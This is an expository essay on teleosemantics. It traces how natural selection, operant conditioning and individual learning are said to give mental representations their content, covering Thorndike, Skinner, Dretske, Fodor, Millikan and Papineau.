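# How Learning, Reinforcement and Other Selection Processes Give Representations Their Content

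## What gives a mental state its content, and why evolution may not be enough

Teleosemantics is a family of theories in the philosophy of mind, dating from the 1980s, on which the content of a mental state (roughly, what it is about) depends on functions, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood. In most of them, functions come from natural selection, so they fit best where a state has a long evolutionary past, as with a frog's response to a passing fly. But much of what people and trained animals represent has no such past, and the same is true of trained machines, if they represent anything. Philosophers have therefore asked whether other processes, especially individual learning, can also give a state its content.

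Suppose Joan looks out of the window at dusk, sees a small fox moving beside the bins and comes to believe that there is a cat in the garden. Her belief is a representation. Its *content* is what it represents, namely that there is a cat in the garden, and the belief is correct if there is one. Its *vehicle* is the physical state that carries this content, presumably a pattern of neural firing in Joan's head. One content can have many vehicles. If Joan calls out "there's a cat", sound waves carry the same content. Since there is no cat, the belief is a *misrepresentation*, which means that it is wrong about the garden but still has its content. If the belief had become a belief about foxes because a fox caused it, Joan would have made no mistake.

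The example of Joan comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), which separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what gives it its particular content. Most of the debate has been about the second question.

Interpretation alone cannot explain how representations get their content, as Papineau (2016) explains in *Teleosemantics*. The word "cat" is about cats because English speakers understand it that way. But to understand a sentence, in the ordinary sense, is to have a thought about what it means, and that thought needs content too. If a further thought has to interpret the first one, then that thought also needs interpreting, and so on without end. So the explanation has to start from facts that do not already involve one thing being about another.

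### Why correlation cannot explain error

Correlation seems like the kind of fact that could give a mental state its content. Smoke means fire, and a certain kind of spot means measles, whether or not anyone notices. A brain state might mean *cat* in the same way, by reliably occurring when cats are near. Philosophers call such a state an *indicator*. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, meaning of this kind can't be false. Colleen's spots mean measles only if she has measles, so if she turns out not to have it, they never meant measles.

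The difficulty is easiest to see in the crudest version of the theory, on which a state represents cats if and only if cats, and nothing else, cause it. Joan's fox is a counterexample, since it also caused the state. *Cat or small fox* does fit the state's causes, but if that is the content, Joan's belief is true. In the same way, the cause of any apparent error becomes part of the content, so the state is never in error. Jerry Fodor, who argued this point in 1984, called it the disjunction problem.

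It does not help much to ask for a usual cause where the crude theory asked for an invariable one. The probability that there is a cat or a fox in the garden, given Joan's state, can never be lower than the probability that there is a cat:

P(cat or fox | state) ≥ P(cat | state)

So a theory that picks the best-correlated condition will tend to pick the wide one, under which Joan is right.

Another repair counts only the causes that operate in normal conditions, such as good light and a sensible distance. This excludes the fox at dusk. But even in good light, a cat produces Joan's state by way of an image on her retina, and the repair doesn't explain why the state is about the cat rather than the image. Fodor also asked why a state that means *cat* in good light should still mean *cat* in bad light, as it must if Joan is to be mistaken there. The word "normal" raises a further problem. If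 it means "usual", the theory again relies on statistics, and if it means "as the visual system is supposed to work", the theory relies on the idea of a function without explaining it. Garson (2024), in *Functions and Populations*, follows the philosopher Karen Neander in suspecting that the main rivals to teleosemantics all do the latter somewhere.

### Functions, and the case of the heart

Functions are an attractive way to explain error because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. A damaged pineal gland that can no longer secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why a doctor describes the gland as damaged and not merely as different. If the content of Joan's state depends on what the state is supposed to do, and it is supposed to occur when there is a cat, then the error on the evening of the fox is the state's failure to do what it is supposed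 to do, since it occurs without a cat.

When teleosemanticists say that a pineal gland is "supposed to" do something, they mean only that it can malfunction, not that anyone ought to do anything because it has a function. The function also cannot ultimately depend on somebody's purposes, because a purpose is itself a state with content, and the account would then be explaining content in terms of content.

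What is needed is an account of functions that meets these conditions, and most teleosemanticists use the *selected-effects* account. Neander (1991), in *Functions as Selected Effects*, defends it as the view that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. With the heart it goes like this:

1. The hearts of our ancestors had several effects. They pumped blood, and they also made a thumping noise.
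2. Pumping blood helped those ancestors to survive and reproduce. The noise did not.
3. Ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the descendants inherited hearts of the same type.
4. So the fact that past hearts pumped blood is part of the explanation of why people have hearts now.
5. Pumping blood is therefore the function of the heart, and the noise is a side effect.

A trait's selected-effects function is the effect that explains, through past selection, why the trait exists now. Biologists explain a zebra's stripes, for example, by the fact that stripes keep off biting flies. In Garson's account, the effect and the stripes it explains belong to different animals, so no effect has to explain its own cause. Stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, those zebras outbred their plainer contemporaries, and this is part of why zebras have stripes today.

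The account also separates what a heart's function is, which depends on its history, from whether the heart can perform that function, which depends on its present condition. A theory of error needs this distinction. A heart in cardiac arrest has the same history as any other heart, so it has the same function, even though it is failing to perform it. On the chief rival, the causal-role account, a part's function is whatever it contributes to the workings of some larger system. As The Brains Blog's *Rethinking Biological Functions* notes, that makes generating pressure waves as much a function of the heart as pumping. The causal-role account also has difficulty with the stopped heart, which no longer contributes anything.

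A trait can have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau gives the example of sperm, nearly all of which die without fertilising an egg. Fertilising eggs is still their function, because the few successes explain why sperm exist. Similarly, a mental state that is wrong most of the time can still have content, provided that the occasions when it was right explain why it survived. The selection that gives a trait its function also has to be fairly recent. The forelimbs of a penguin's remote ancestors evolved for flight, but nobody thinks a penguin's flipper is malfunctioning because the penguin doesn't fly.

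### The frog and the speck

The standard test case comes from neurophysiology. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin and colleagues (1959) reported that a frog surrounded by food will starve if the food does not move. It chooses food by size and movement alone, and will leap at any insect-sized object that moves like an insect. Recording from the optic nerve, they found a class of fibres that they were tempted to call "bug perceivers". In a passage reproduced in NYU's *Perception Lecture Notes*, they describe waving a large colour photograph of a frog's habitat in front of the animal and getting no response from the fibres. When they held a fly-sized object against the picture with a magnet and moved only the object, the fibres responded strongly.

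The reasoning about the heart also applies to these fibres. In ancestral frogs, they fired when a dark speck went by, and the firing triggered a snap of the tongue. The frog ate if the speck was an insect and got nothing if it was a bit of dirt. Only the occasions when it caught an insect helped frogs to survive, so only those occasions explain why frogs now have this wiring. The firing's function is therefore to trigger a snap when there is an insect to catch, and on the most familiar teleosemantic reading its content is that there is an insect there. If an experimenter flicks a pellet past and the fibres fire, the frog snaps at it and has misrepresented it as an insect. Correlation alone would not explain why this is a misrepresentation, because the fibres correlate best with small, dark, moving things, and the pellet is one.

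Teleosemanticists have long disagreed about what the same frog represents. The specks that fed its ancestors were flies, but they were also food, and small, dark and moving. Selection favoured frogs that snapped at them, and that history seems to fit all three descriptions. The choice of description affects what counts as a mistake. A frog whose state means *small, dark, moving thing* is not mistaken about the pellet, while a frog whose state means *food* would be mistaken about a fly with no nourishment in it. This problem is called *content indeterminacy*, because the facts that are meant to fix the content fit several contents equally well. Teleosemanticists have given different answers to it. Papineau holds that the frog represents a flying insect, Millikan that it represents frog food, and Neander that it represents something small, dark and moving.

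### Beliefs with no evolutionary past

Whichever of these is right, frogs and flies have a long shared history. Our ancestors had no such history with microwave ovens or traffic lights, two of the examples that Garson and Papineau (2019) use in *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* to state what they call the problem of novel contents. If a state's content depends on its function, and its function depends on what natural selection favoured it for, then no state is about traffic lights, because natural selection has favoured no state for its relation to them. That conclusion is absurd, since drivers think about traffic lights every day.

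The objection is nearly as old as the theory. Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, finds it in Dretske (1986), Kim Sterelny (1990), Christopher Peacocke (1992) and several later writers. Kingsbury (2006), in *A Proper Understanding of Millikan*, lists it among the difficulties that only teleological theories of content face. A theory that relies on present correlations, for instance, has no special difficulty explaining how we represent a recent invention, as long as the invention now causes the right states.

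"Novel" covers two different cases. A child who tries a sweet that came on the market last month will soon have beliefs about it, though none of the child's ancestors ever met one. Protons, by contrast, were in every meal those ancestors ate and every predator they fled. Because protons were everywhere, no creature could have gained by acting one way when they were present and another when they were absent, so selection could not have favored creatures that did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this point about quarks and adds that we can also think about the future and about things that do not exist, which cannot have affected anyone's fitness either. An account that explains beliefs about the new sweet may therefore fail to explain thoughts about protons.

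A defender of teleosemantics can hardly treat such beliefs as marginal. Papineau himself grants that most human mental representations come from individual development, not evolution. If the theory covers only what evolution built in, it applies to representations of flies and perhaps faces, but leaves out most of what people think.

One reply is that new thoughts can combine old concepts. Papineau doubts that anyone before him had thought that old tables make good toothpicks, yet anyone who has the concepts in that sentence can understand it. This is right, but it doesn't explain how the concepts get their content, and nobody supposes that genes spread because they gave people the concept of a toothpick.

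A better reply is that natural selection built the capacity to learn, which produces the beliefs. Few would deny this, but the same capacity gives a child beliefs about a new sweet and about buses. It is not obvious how something so general could settle that a given state is about the sweet and not about its wrapper, or about sugar. Something more must explain how the general capacity yields the particular content. Millikan holds that a learned state takes its function from the mechanism that produced it, while Papineau and Dretske appeal to the learning itself, which they think does within one lifetime something like what natural selection does over many generations.

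Three kinds of learning come up again and again in this debate. *Operant conditioning* is learning in which behaviour becomes more or less frequent because of its consequences: a rat that gets food when it presses a lever comes to press the lever more. *Reinforcement learning*, in computing, is a class of methods in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and changes so that the actions that lead to more reward become more probable. *Gradient descent* is a procedure for adjusting the numbers, or weights, inside a model such as an artificial neural network. It works out how a small change in each weight would alter a measure of error, and then moves every weight a little way in the direction that reduces the error:

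new *w* = old *w* − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, *L* is the measure of error and η sets the size of the step. The last two methods overlap, since many programs use gradient descent for reinforcement learning.

Philosophers have proposed that functions can come not only from evolution but also from individual learning, selection among synapses (the junctions between neurons), the transmission of words and customs within a culture, the contribution a part makes to maintaining the system that maintains it, a designer's intentions, and the training of a machine. To give a belief about protons its content, any of these would have to determine what the belief is supposed to correspond to, as evolution does for the frog's mental state, so that the belief can be wrong.

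## Learning as selection by consequences, from Thorndike to Dretske's learning period (1898–1984)

Philosophers later drew on a view of learning that came from psychologists who worked long before teleosemantics and were not trying to explain content. In *Animal Intelligence* (1898), the American psychologist Edward Thorndike described shutting hungry cats in wooden boxes with food outside. A cat could open the door by, for example, pulling a wire loop. At first it clawed and bit at everything within reach until it happened to catch the loop. Over repeated trials it stopped making the useless movements and escaped much faster. The improvement was mostly gradual. Thorndike took this as evidence that the cat had not understood the latch, since understanding should have made it improve suddenly.

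Under Thorndike's *law of effect*, when an animal responds to a situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more likely in that situation, and those closely followed by discomfort become less likely. Thorndike defined a satisfying state of affairs by behaviour, as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to get or keep. This matters for anyone hoping to use the law to explain content, because the definition doesn't require satisfaction to be a mental state with content of its own.

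In *Selection by Consequences* (1981), the behaviourist B. F. Skinner explicitly compared learning with evolution, arguing that one kind of causation works at three levels. Natural selection shapes a species through the effects of traits on survival and reproduction. Operant conditioning shapes an individual's behaviour through effects such as getting food. A cultural practice, such as a way of growing crops, persists because it helps the group that follows it solve its problems. In each case, something exists now because of the effects of earlier things like it, and nobody needs to have foreseen the result. Skinner thought that this also made it unnecessary to talk about mental representations, but a philosopher can accept the three levels without accepting that claim.

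The psychologist Donald Campbell had already described the pattern more abstractly in 1960, under the name *blind variation and selective retention*. It requires a source of variations, a consistent way of favouring some over others, and a way of preserving the favoured ones. A variation is blind if the fact that it would work makes it no more likely to occur, so blind variations need not be random. Campbell thought that the pattern covered creative thinking as well as trial and error in overt behaviour, because people can try out moves in their heads and discard most of them.

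Daniel Dennett developed a similar thought into a defence of Thorndike. By the time he published *Why the Law of Effect Will Not Go Away* (1975), most psychologists had given up behaviourism, partly because people and animals often do the right thing the first time, which past rewards for that response cannot explain. Dennett replied that selection can happen inside the brain, where one process generates candidate actions, another tests them, and only those that pass are carried out. Programmers call this *generate-and-test*. The tester's ability to pick the right action also needs explaining, so it has to come from earlier selection, in evolution or in learning. Dennett concluded that any adequate explanation of intelligence would include some version of the law of effect, because such an explanation cannot start from something that is already intelligent. If he is right, learning selects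 inner states too, and these, unlike a cat's paw movements, are plausible vehicles of content.

### Wright's analysis of function

None of this yet gives anything a function. The philosopher Larry Wright provided the link in *Functions* (1973), although learning was not his main concern. On his analysis, to say that the function of X is Z is to say two things:

(a) X is there because it does Z.

(b) Z is a consequence of X's being there.

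Clause (a) separates functions from lucky effects. A belt buckle may stop a bullet, but the buckle isn't there because it stops bullets, so that is not its function. Clause (b) excludes some effects that satisfy clause (a). Oxygen is in the human bloodstream because it combines with haemoglobin, the protein that carries it, so combining with haemoglobin satisfies clause (a). But it fails clause (b), because it is how the oxygen gets into the blood and not a result of the oxygen being there. Supplying energy satisfies both clauses, so it is the oxygen's function.

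Wright wanted one analysis for both organs and tools, so he did not restrict the word "because" to one kind of explanation. A can-opener is in the drawer because somebody wanted cans opened, and a heart is in the chest because of natural selection. Neither clause of his analysis refers to genes, offspring or even living things, so it can also apply to learned habits. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food has the habit because pressing produced food, and food is a consequence of its having the habit. By Wright's analysis, the habit has the function of getting food, which it acquired within the rat's lifetime. If someone disconnects the lever, pressing no longer produces food and the habit fails to perform its function.

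The analysis is too broad. In 1976 Christopher Boorse gave the counterexample of a scientist who notices a break in a rubber hose carrying chlorine, but the escaping gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The break persists because it releases gas, and the release is a consequence of the break, so the analysis wrongly implies that the break has the function of releasing gas. The selected-effects account, which Neander later defended, avoids this result by requiring past selection for the effect instead of accepting any causal explanation. On that account, learned habits have functions only if learning is a kind of selection, and whether conditioning strictly counts as one became a separate dispute.

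Something can also have a function without having content. A heart has a function but is not about anything, and the same may be true of a habit of pressing levers. So far, the rat's history supplies only a standard of success for its behaviour, but a theory of content needs a standard of correctness for states that are about the world.

### Dretske's learning period

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Fred Dretske started with the correlation between inner states and the world. Correlation alone doesn't allow an inner state to be wrong about the world, so he used learning to explain how error is possible. His theory did not include selection by consequences.

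Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines information by a conditional probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. Dretske had several reasons for insisting on certainty. Suppose that 0.91 were enough, that one signal reports the world with that probability, and that a second signal reports the first equally well. The second may then report the world with a probability of only about 0.83, so information would disappear along a chain in which every link had passed it on. The obvious worry is that nothing in life is certain. Dretske replied that we always judge a channel against conditions that we treat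 as fixed. The spring in a voltmeter could suddenly go slack, but we don't count that possibility when we ask what the needle tells us about the voltage.

Like the meaning of Colleen's spots, information in this sense can't be false. A belief can be, so its content can't simply be the information it carries at the time. Dretske illustrated the difference with a map. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry that information, and it still means water when a careless mapmaker puts it in the wrong place. No one assigns a pattern of neural firing the role of carrying information, but Dretske proposed that the pattern acquires such a role during learning.

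Suppose a father teaches his daughter to pick out robins. He shows her robins among sparrows and blackbirds, close by and in good light, and tells her when she is right. At first she may say "robin" to anything small and brown. After enough correction, some structure in her brain, call it R, becomes active when she sees a robin and not when she sees the other birds. Under those conditions R carries the information that the bird is a robin. A week after the lessons end, she sees a chaffinch across a foggy field, R becomes active, and she says "robin". The light reaching her eyes doesn't carry the information that there is a robin, because there isn't one. But R still has the content it acquired in the lessons, so she falsely believes that the bird is a robin. In Dretske's own example, the child has learned "bird" and says it on seeing an aeroplane.

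Every robin is a bird and has a heart, so whenever R carried information about a robin during the lessons, it also carried information about a bird and a heart. Dretske chose the most specific piece of information, in which the others are nested. A related problem arises when a child learns the word "water". Every sample of water contains oxygen atoms, so one could ask why she isn't learning to detect oxygen instead. Dretske answered by looking at which properties of the samples cause her response. If she is shown rust, which also contains oxygen, she will not call it water.

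### Fodor's objections

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, called the learning period "ingenious but hopeless". His first objection was that no principled line separates learning from what follows. The girl does not stop practising with R and start using it in earnest at any particular moment. Yet Dretske's theory depends on such a moment, because the same response to a chaffinch helps fix R's content if it comes before and is a mistake if it comes after.

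The vague boundary at the end of learning matters for Dretske's account because the difference between truth and falsity depends on it. Not every vague boundary is a serious fault, since there is also no exact moment at which a child becomes an adult. Cummins (1989), in *Meaning and Mental Representation*, adds that animals seem to learn to identify things without ever becoming perfect at it. Dretske could stipulate that only training that produces a perfect indicator counts as learning, but then there might be no learning at all.

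The theory also makes error impossible during the learning period, when one would expect it to be most common. The University of Houston's *Meaning Seminar Notes Week 6* suggest replying on Dretske's behalf that the beginner's errors are mismatches between what she does and what she ought to do, and need not be states with false content. This seems defensible for the first lesson, when R hardly exists. It is harder to accept near the end, when the girl gets nineteen out of twenty birds right and, on this reply, still has no false belief about the twentieth.

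Fodor also noted that only learned symbols get their content this way, so innate information could never be false. This is a serious problem for Fodor, who thinks much of the mind is innate, but it is less serious for someone who accepts that evolution fixes the contents of innate states and learning fixes the rest.

Fodor's main objection would apply even if training had a definite end and the girl had made no errors during it. Suppose the chaffinch had crossed the foggy field on the last day of the lessons. It would have activated R then, just as it did a week later, and only by chance did it not appear. The lessons therefore established a correlation between R and *robin or chaffinch in fog*. If that is R's content, the girl's later response is true, and the disjunction problem returns.

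Dretske defined information partly by what would happen, not only by what does, so he could not easily reply that only the birds that actually appeared matter. Fodor pointed out that in another case Dretske had accepted that a concept can cover things absent from the learning period. In that case, a planet has two liquids that look and taste alike, H₂O and a different chemical, XYZ, and someone there learns the word "water" from samples of XYZ alone. Dretske held that this person's concept covers both liquids, because H₂O would have produced the same response. By the same reasoning, R covers the chaffinch.

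### The replies, and the move to functions

One possible reply is that the fog would have spoiled the lesson. Dretske stressed that teachers take care to provide clear signals, so perhaps R's content is the information it carries in good conditions like those of the lessons. Cummins reads the theory this way. But the theory is then a version of the appeal to normal conditions and inherits its difficulties. Even in good light, a well-made model of a robin could still trigger R.

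A more promising reply, which Fodor himself considered, appeals to correction. If the girl had said "robin" to the chaffinch during the lessons, her father would have corrected her, but he would not have corrected her for saying it to a robin. This distinguishes the two birds, but Fodor rejected the reply, objecting that it abandons Dretske's principle that correlation determines content and that it relies on what the father intends to teach, which again explains content in terms of content. Gökel (2018), in *The Trouble of Misrepresentation in Dretske's Information-Theoretic Account*, makes the same objection and extends it to schooling and social convention.

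The complaint about intentions holds for the father, but correction does not always need a teacher. A young bird that pecks at a pebble gets nothing to eat, whatever anyone intended. Under the law of effect, such consequences weaken some responses and strengthen others without anyone having to know which response is correct. They could therefore distinguish a robin from a chaffinch wherever the difference mattered to the learner. This would not save the 1981 theory, because content would then depend partly on the effects of responding rather than on correlation alone.

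Fodor's own discussion also led towards functions. He compared a thermometer with a coin in his pocket. The coin's diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature, and nothing determines which of the two the coin represents and which is a background condition. We can make this distinction for a thermometer because its purpose is to measure the air temperature. Fodor concluded that we can say which conditions are normal only for things that have a purpose, and he thought it plausible that some purposes are natural and do not depend on anyone's intentions.

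Dretske moved in this direction in his 1986 paper *Misrepresentation*, where he proposed that a state means that something is F if it has the function of indicating this. Cummins illustrates the idea with a fuel gauge on a tank full of water. The gauge reads "full", and it is wrong about the fuel because its function is to indicate fuel. Dretske now used learning to identify what a state has the function of indicating. An animal that can learn new cues will respond to one sign of food this month and another the next, so its inner state consistently tracks only the food. Dretske argued that if the state has a constant function, that function must be to indicate food and not any of the signs.

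Cummins grants that this excludes contents about the signs, but he doubts that it helps with lookalikes. Dretske allowed a state the function of indicating something only if the two would occur together in optimal conditions, so his account still depends on the good conditions of the learning period. Slater, in *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), also argues that appealing to learning doesn't establish that error is possible. Their criticism seems fair, since Dretske's 1986 paper doesn't explain how learning could give a state one indicating function rather than another. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that reward does this by giving an indicator control over behaviour because of what it indicates.

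## Two routes from selection to learned content: Millikan and Papineau (1984–1993)

In 1984, the year Fodor attacked the learning period, Ruth Millikan and David Papineau each published a teleosemantic theory meant to cover learned beliefs. Both held that functions come from selection, but Millikan traced a learned belief's function to the evolved mechanism that produced it, while Papineau traced it to the learning itself.

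Millikan's account appeared in her book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, which introduced the term "proper function". By "proper" she meant "own", as in "property". Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, later condensed the definition into two clauses. Roughly, an item A has the proper function F if one of these holds:

(1) A is a copy of earlier items that did F, they did F partly because of the properties that A copies, and A exists because they did F.

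(2) A is the product of a device that, in its circumstances, had the proper function of doing F, and that normally does F by producing something like A.

Clause (1) defines *direct* proper functions, such as the heart's function of pumping blood. It does not mention genes, and Millikan also applied it to words and customs, which people copy from one another. Clause (2) defines *derived* proper functions, which she used to explain new beliefs.

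### The chameleon's skin

Millikan's standard illustration is a chameleon that changes colour to hide from predators. (Roloff notes that real chameleons may also change colour to signal to each other, but this doesn't affect the argument.) A mechanism in the skin rearranges the pigment. Natural selection favoured this mechanism for matching the skin to whatever the animal was sitting on, not simply for turning chameleons brown, since a brown chameleon on a green leaf is easy to see. Millikan calls this a *relational* proper function, meaning a function of producing something that stands in a certain relation to something else. It is still a direct function, since chameleons have the mechanism today because earlier mechanisms of the same type produced matches.

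Suppose that a chameleon settles on bark with a mottled pattern that no chameleon has sat on before. The mechanism is supposed to match the background, so for the moment it is supposed to produce this mottled pattern. Millikan calls this an *adapted* proper function of the mechanism, and she calls the bark the *adaptor*. When the chameleon moves to a leaf, the mechanism loses this adapted function but keeps its relational function of matching the background.

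The pattern on the skin also has the function of hiding the chameleon. This can't be a direct function, because the pattern is not a copy of any earlier pattern. It is derived from the mechanism's function of hiding the chameleon, which the mechanism performs by producing the pattern. On Roloff's reconstruction, a product acquires only those functions that its producer performs by producing it. If the mechanism also did something useful unrelated to the pattern, the pattern would not acquire that function.

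A new product can also fail at its function. If the mechanism goes slightly wrong and the skin comes out too pale, Millikan still counts hiding the chameleon as the pale skin's function, provided the mechanism produced it in roughly the way it produced good matches in the past. She calls the explanation of those past successes a *Normal* explanation. She capitalizes the N to distinguish it from an explanation of what usually happens, since a mechanism may have been selected because of rare successes.

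Millikan (2002), in *Biofunctions*, argues that evolution can give a function to a pattern that never occurred during evolution, because we should describe a function as generally as the explanation of its performance allows. She takes an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober. Fruit flies that live in high heat for many generations develop thick skins, which would keep out cold equally well. Since the skins would work in the same way in both cases, it is better to say that they are for insulation than for protection against heat. Similarly, a chameleon on strange bark hides in exactly the way that its ancestors hid on familiar leaves.

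Critics have found the distinction between direct and derived functions artificial. Garson considers it a cumbersome way to readmit functions that the definition of direct functions had excluded, and Capraru (2024) objects that it leaves two kinds of function with no common basis. Roloff replies that adapted and derived functions are only redescriptions of relational ones. This seems right about the mechanism, because anything supposed to match its background is supposed to produce mottling when the background is mottled. The reply seems less convincing for the pattern, which is distinct from the mechanism and was not itself selected, so Millikan does need clause (2) to give it a function.

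### From skin colour to belief

Millikan needs something more to explain content, because the chameleon's skin is not about the bark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view as follows. Every representation passes from a *producer*, which makes it, to a *consumer*, which acts on it, and a rule pairs each representation with a condition in the world. A representation's content is the condition that, according to this rule, must hold for the consumer to perform its functions in the Normal way.

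Millikan's usual example is the honeybee dance. The angle of the dance varies with the direction of nectar from the hive, and the bees that watch it fly off in the corresponding direction. Even if no bee has ever danced at today's exact angle, the mechanism that produces dances has the relational function of producing one that corresponds to the nectar's location, so today's dance has the derived function of sending the other bees, say, south-south-west. Its content is that there is nectar in that direction, because the rule that explains how bees found nectar in the past also applies to the new angle.

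The rule also provides a standard of correctness that doesn't depend on the outcome in a particular case. In Millikan's *A Bet With Peacocke*, bees follow a mistaken dance but find nectar anyway, because a strong wind blows them off course and onto it. The dance is still wrong, since such accidents are not why bees came to dance.

Learned beliefs take more steps. Suppose that a child finds a new kind of toffee in a kitchen drawer. On Millikan's account, as Roloff develops it, her belief that there is toffee in the drawer could get its content like this:

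1. Natural selection favoured mechanisms that form concepts, because they enabled our ancestors to collect and use information about the kinds of thing they encountered. These mechanisms have the relational function of producing concepts that suit whatever the individual encounters.
2. The child encounters the toffee, which is now the adaptor. Her concept-forming mechanisms acquire the adapted function of producing a concept of this toffee.
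3. The resulting concept has the derived function of collecting and storing information about the toffee.
4. Other mechanisms, whose relational function is to produce beliefs that correspond to how things are, use the concept to form the belief that there is toffee in the drawer. The belief has the derived function of guiding her behaviour in a way that suits this condition.
5. If her brother has eaten the toffee, the condition does not hold and the belief is false.

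Roloff applies the same reasoning to someone who hears about democracy for the first time. Neither toffee nor democracy needs to have existed when the mechanisms evolved.

### Papineau's alternative

Papineau first proposed his theory in *Representation and Explanation* (1984), where he criticised functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role between perception and behaviour. He argued that functionalism describes the structure of the mind but leaves out the purposes of its parts, and that content depends on those purposes. In his book *Reality and Representation* (1987), he held that something is present in order to produce an effect if "some past selection process" favoured it because it produced that effect. Like Wright's analysis, this account doesn't mention genes, so learning can supply purposes if it is a selection process.

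Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, retells the one human example that Papineau gave in the 1987 book. A small child points at things and tries to name their colours. When he points at something blue, he is rewarded if he forms a belief that leads him to say "blue", but not if he forms one that leads him to say "red". His tendency to form the first belief in front of blue things becomes fixed, and he stops forming the second. He now has the first belief because of its past association with blue things, so its purpose is to occur when there is something blue, and it is false if it occurs in front of something green.

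The example has two weaknesses. Kingsbury cites evidence that infants can distinguish colours by four months, long before anyone could reward them for saying "blue", so the reward is more likely to fix a belief about the word than about the colour. The example also depends on an adult who already has the concept of blue, which recalls Fodor's complaint about the father who teaches his daughter to recognise robins. But in *The Teleological Theory of Representation*, Papineau (1993) gives an example without a teacher, in which a pigeon presses a bar to get food. He concludes that a belief or desire can have a genuine purpose without being innate, as long as individual learning selected it.

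Papineau still had to say which of the many conditions that accompany a belief is its content. He starts from the fact that beliefs have no results of their own, because what people do with a belief depends on what they want. If the child wants toffee, her belief leads her to open the drawer, but if she wants to annoy her brother, it may lead her to hide the toffee. What true beliefs have in common is that they lead to actions that satisfy desires. For a belief *b* and a desire *d*:

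If *b* is true, acting on *b* and *d* brings about what *d* is a desire for.

This principle is like one equation with two unknowns, since both the truth condition of the belief *b* and the object of the desire *d* need explaining. If we changed what all of someone's beliefs and desires are about, making the same swaps in both, the principle would still hold. Papineau therefore uses selection to determine what desires are for first. On his account, a desire is for whatever result selection favoured it for producing, and a belief's truth condition is the one that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires involved. Since most actions depend on several beliefs, he proposes to find the truth conditions of all a person's beliefs together, as one solves simultaneous equations.

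On this account, a belief's content depends on what people want, even when getting it does them no biological good. Papineau imagines a coward, Cuthbert, who believes that he won't be hurt in battle. He believes this because evolution has given people a tendency to do so, so that they will fight. The belief may make Cuthbert fight even if it is false. But he most wants to stay unhurt, and the belief helps him do that only if it is true. So its content is that he won't be hurt.

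Learned desires are harder to explain because many, such as the desire to be rich and famous, are likely to remain unsatisfied, as Devitt (1991) points out in *Naturalistic Representation*. If a desire has never produced its result, learning can't have favoured it for producing that result, yet the desire clearly has content. Perhaps such desires combine concepts that have already proved useful elsewhere. Papineau said in 1987 that a concept's purpose is to let us form certain beliefs, but Devitt found his treatment very quick.

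### The same belief on both accounts

In his later work, Papineau gives a schema that helps compare the two accounts. Suppose a system responds to a state R with behaviour B, and the system's purpose is to achieve an end E. Then R represents the condition C that ensures B leads to E. For the child and the toffee, R is a state of her brain, B is opening the drawer, E is getting toffee, and C is that there is toffee in the drawer. Suppose also that she has already opened the drawer and found toffee many times.

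| | R has a derived function | R has a direct function from learning |
|---|---|---|
| What selection favoured | Our ancestors' mechanisms for forming concepts and beliefs | The child's tendency to be in R when there is toffee in the drawer |
| How long it took | Many generations | A few days or weeks |
| Why R has its function | Mechanisms with functions of their own produced it | In the past, R led her to toffee |
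| Content of R | There is toffee in the drawer | There is toffee in the drawer |
| When R is false | There is no toffee in the drawer | There is no toffee in the drawer |

The accounts agree here because the child's learning mechanisms work as they did in her ancestors and she has had time to learn from the results. If either condition fails, the accounts can disagree.

The two accounts disagree about the first time she has the belief, before she has ever opened the drawer. On Millikan's account, the belief has content as soon as the right mechanisms have produced it, while on Papineau's it has none until selection has favoured beliefs of that type. Devitt objects that a state can surely be a belief with a definite content before then. Papineau could reply, as he might about unsatisfied desires, that the new belief combines older concepts. But if the concept of the toffee is also new, the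 same problem arises for that concept.

Millikan's account has the opposite difficulty with the first animal to have a learning mechanism. No earlier mechanism of that type existed for selection to favour, so the mechanism has no function. Roloff accepts that nothing it produces therefore has a function either. The animal's learned states would have no content, however successfully it learned to find food. On Papineau's account, those states could acquire content within the animal's lifetime.

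A third difference arises when learning produces a habit that the learning mechanism did not evolve to produce, such as drug-taking. When an animal's behaviour brings it something good, its brain releases dopamine, which strengthens the neural connections behind the behaviour. Nicotine and amphetamines trigger dopamine release whether or not anything good has happened, so they strengthen the connections that led to taking the drug. In 2019, Garson and Papineau argued that these connections acquire the function of getting the drug, but that this is not a derived function, because the conditioning system is not working as it evolved to.

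Roloff replies that Millikan never required a product's history to be fully Normal, since otherwise there could be no malformed products or false beliefs. Dopamine strengthens a smoker's neural connections in the usual way, and only its cause is unusual, so the connections still have derived functions. This is a fair reading of Millikan, but it doesn't settle which functions they have. If conditioning evolved to repeat whatever brings a biological benefit, the smoker's connections are supposed to bring a benefit and fail when they bring only nicotine, whereas on the direct account they succeed. A brain state that makes the smoker reach for a packet might therefore be a true representation of nicotine on the direct account and a false representation of something beneficial on the other. The accounts agree only if the relevant function of conditioning is to repeat whatever releases dopamine,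 and it is not obvious how to choose between these two descriptions of its function.

### How far derived content depends on evolution

Millikan writes in *A Bet With Peacocke* that to explain the content of a human belief or desire, one must go back at least as far as the evolution of the mechanisms that form concepts. But this doesn't mean that the content of a learned belief itself evolved. Millikan rejects the common assumption that whatever evolution designed must be inborn and the same in everyone with the same genes. Some genes were selected because of effects that vary with the environment, and in those cases what evolved is a way for the individual animal to adapt to its own surroundings. Her examples include imitation, conditioning, perception, inference and being told things.

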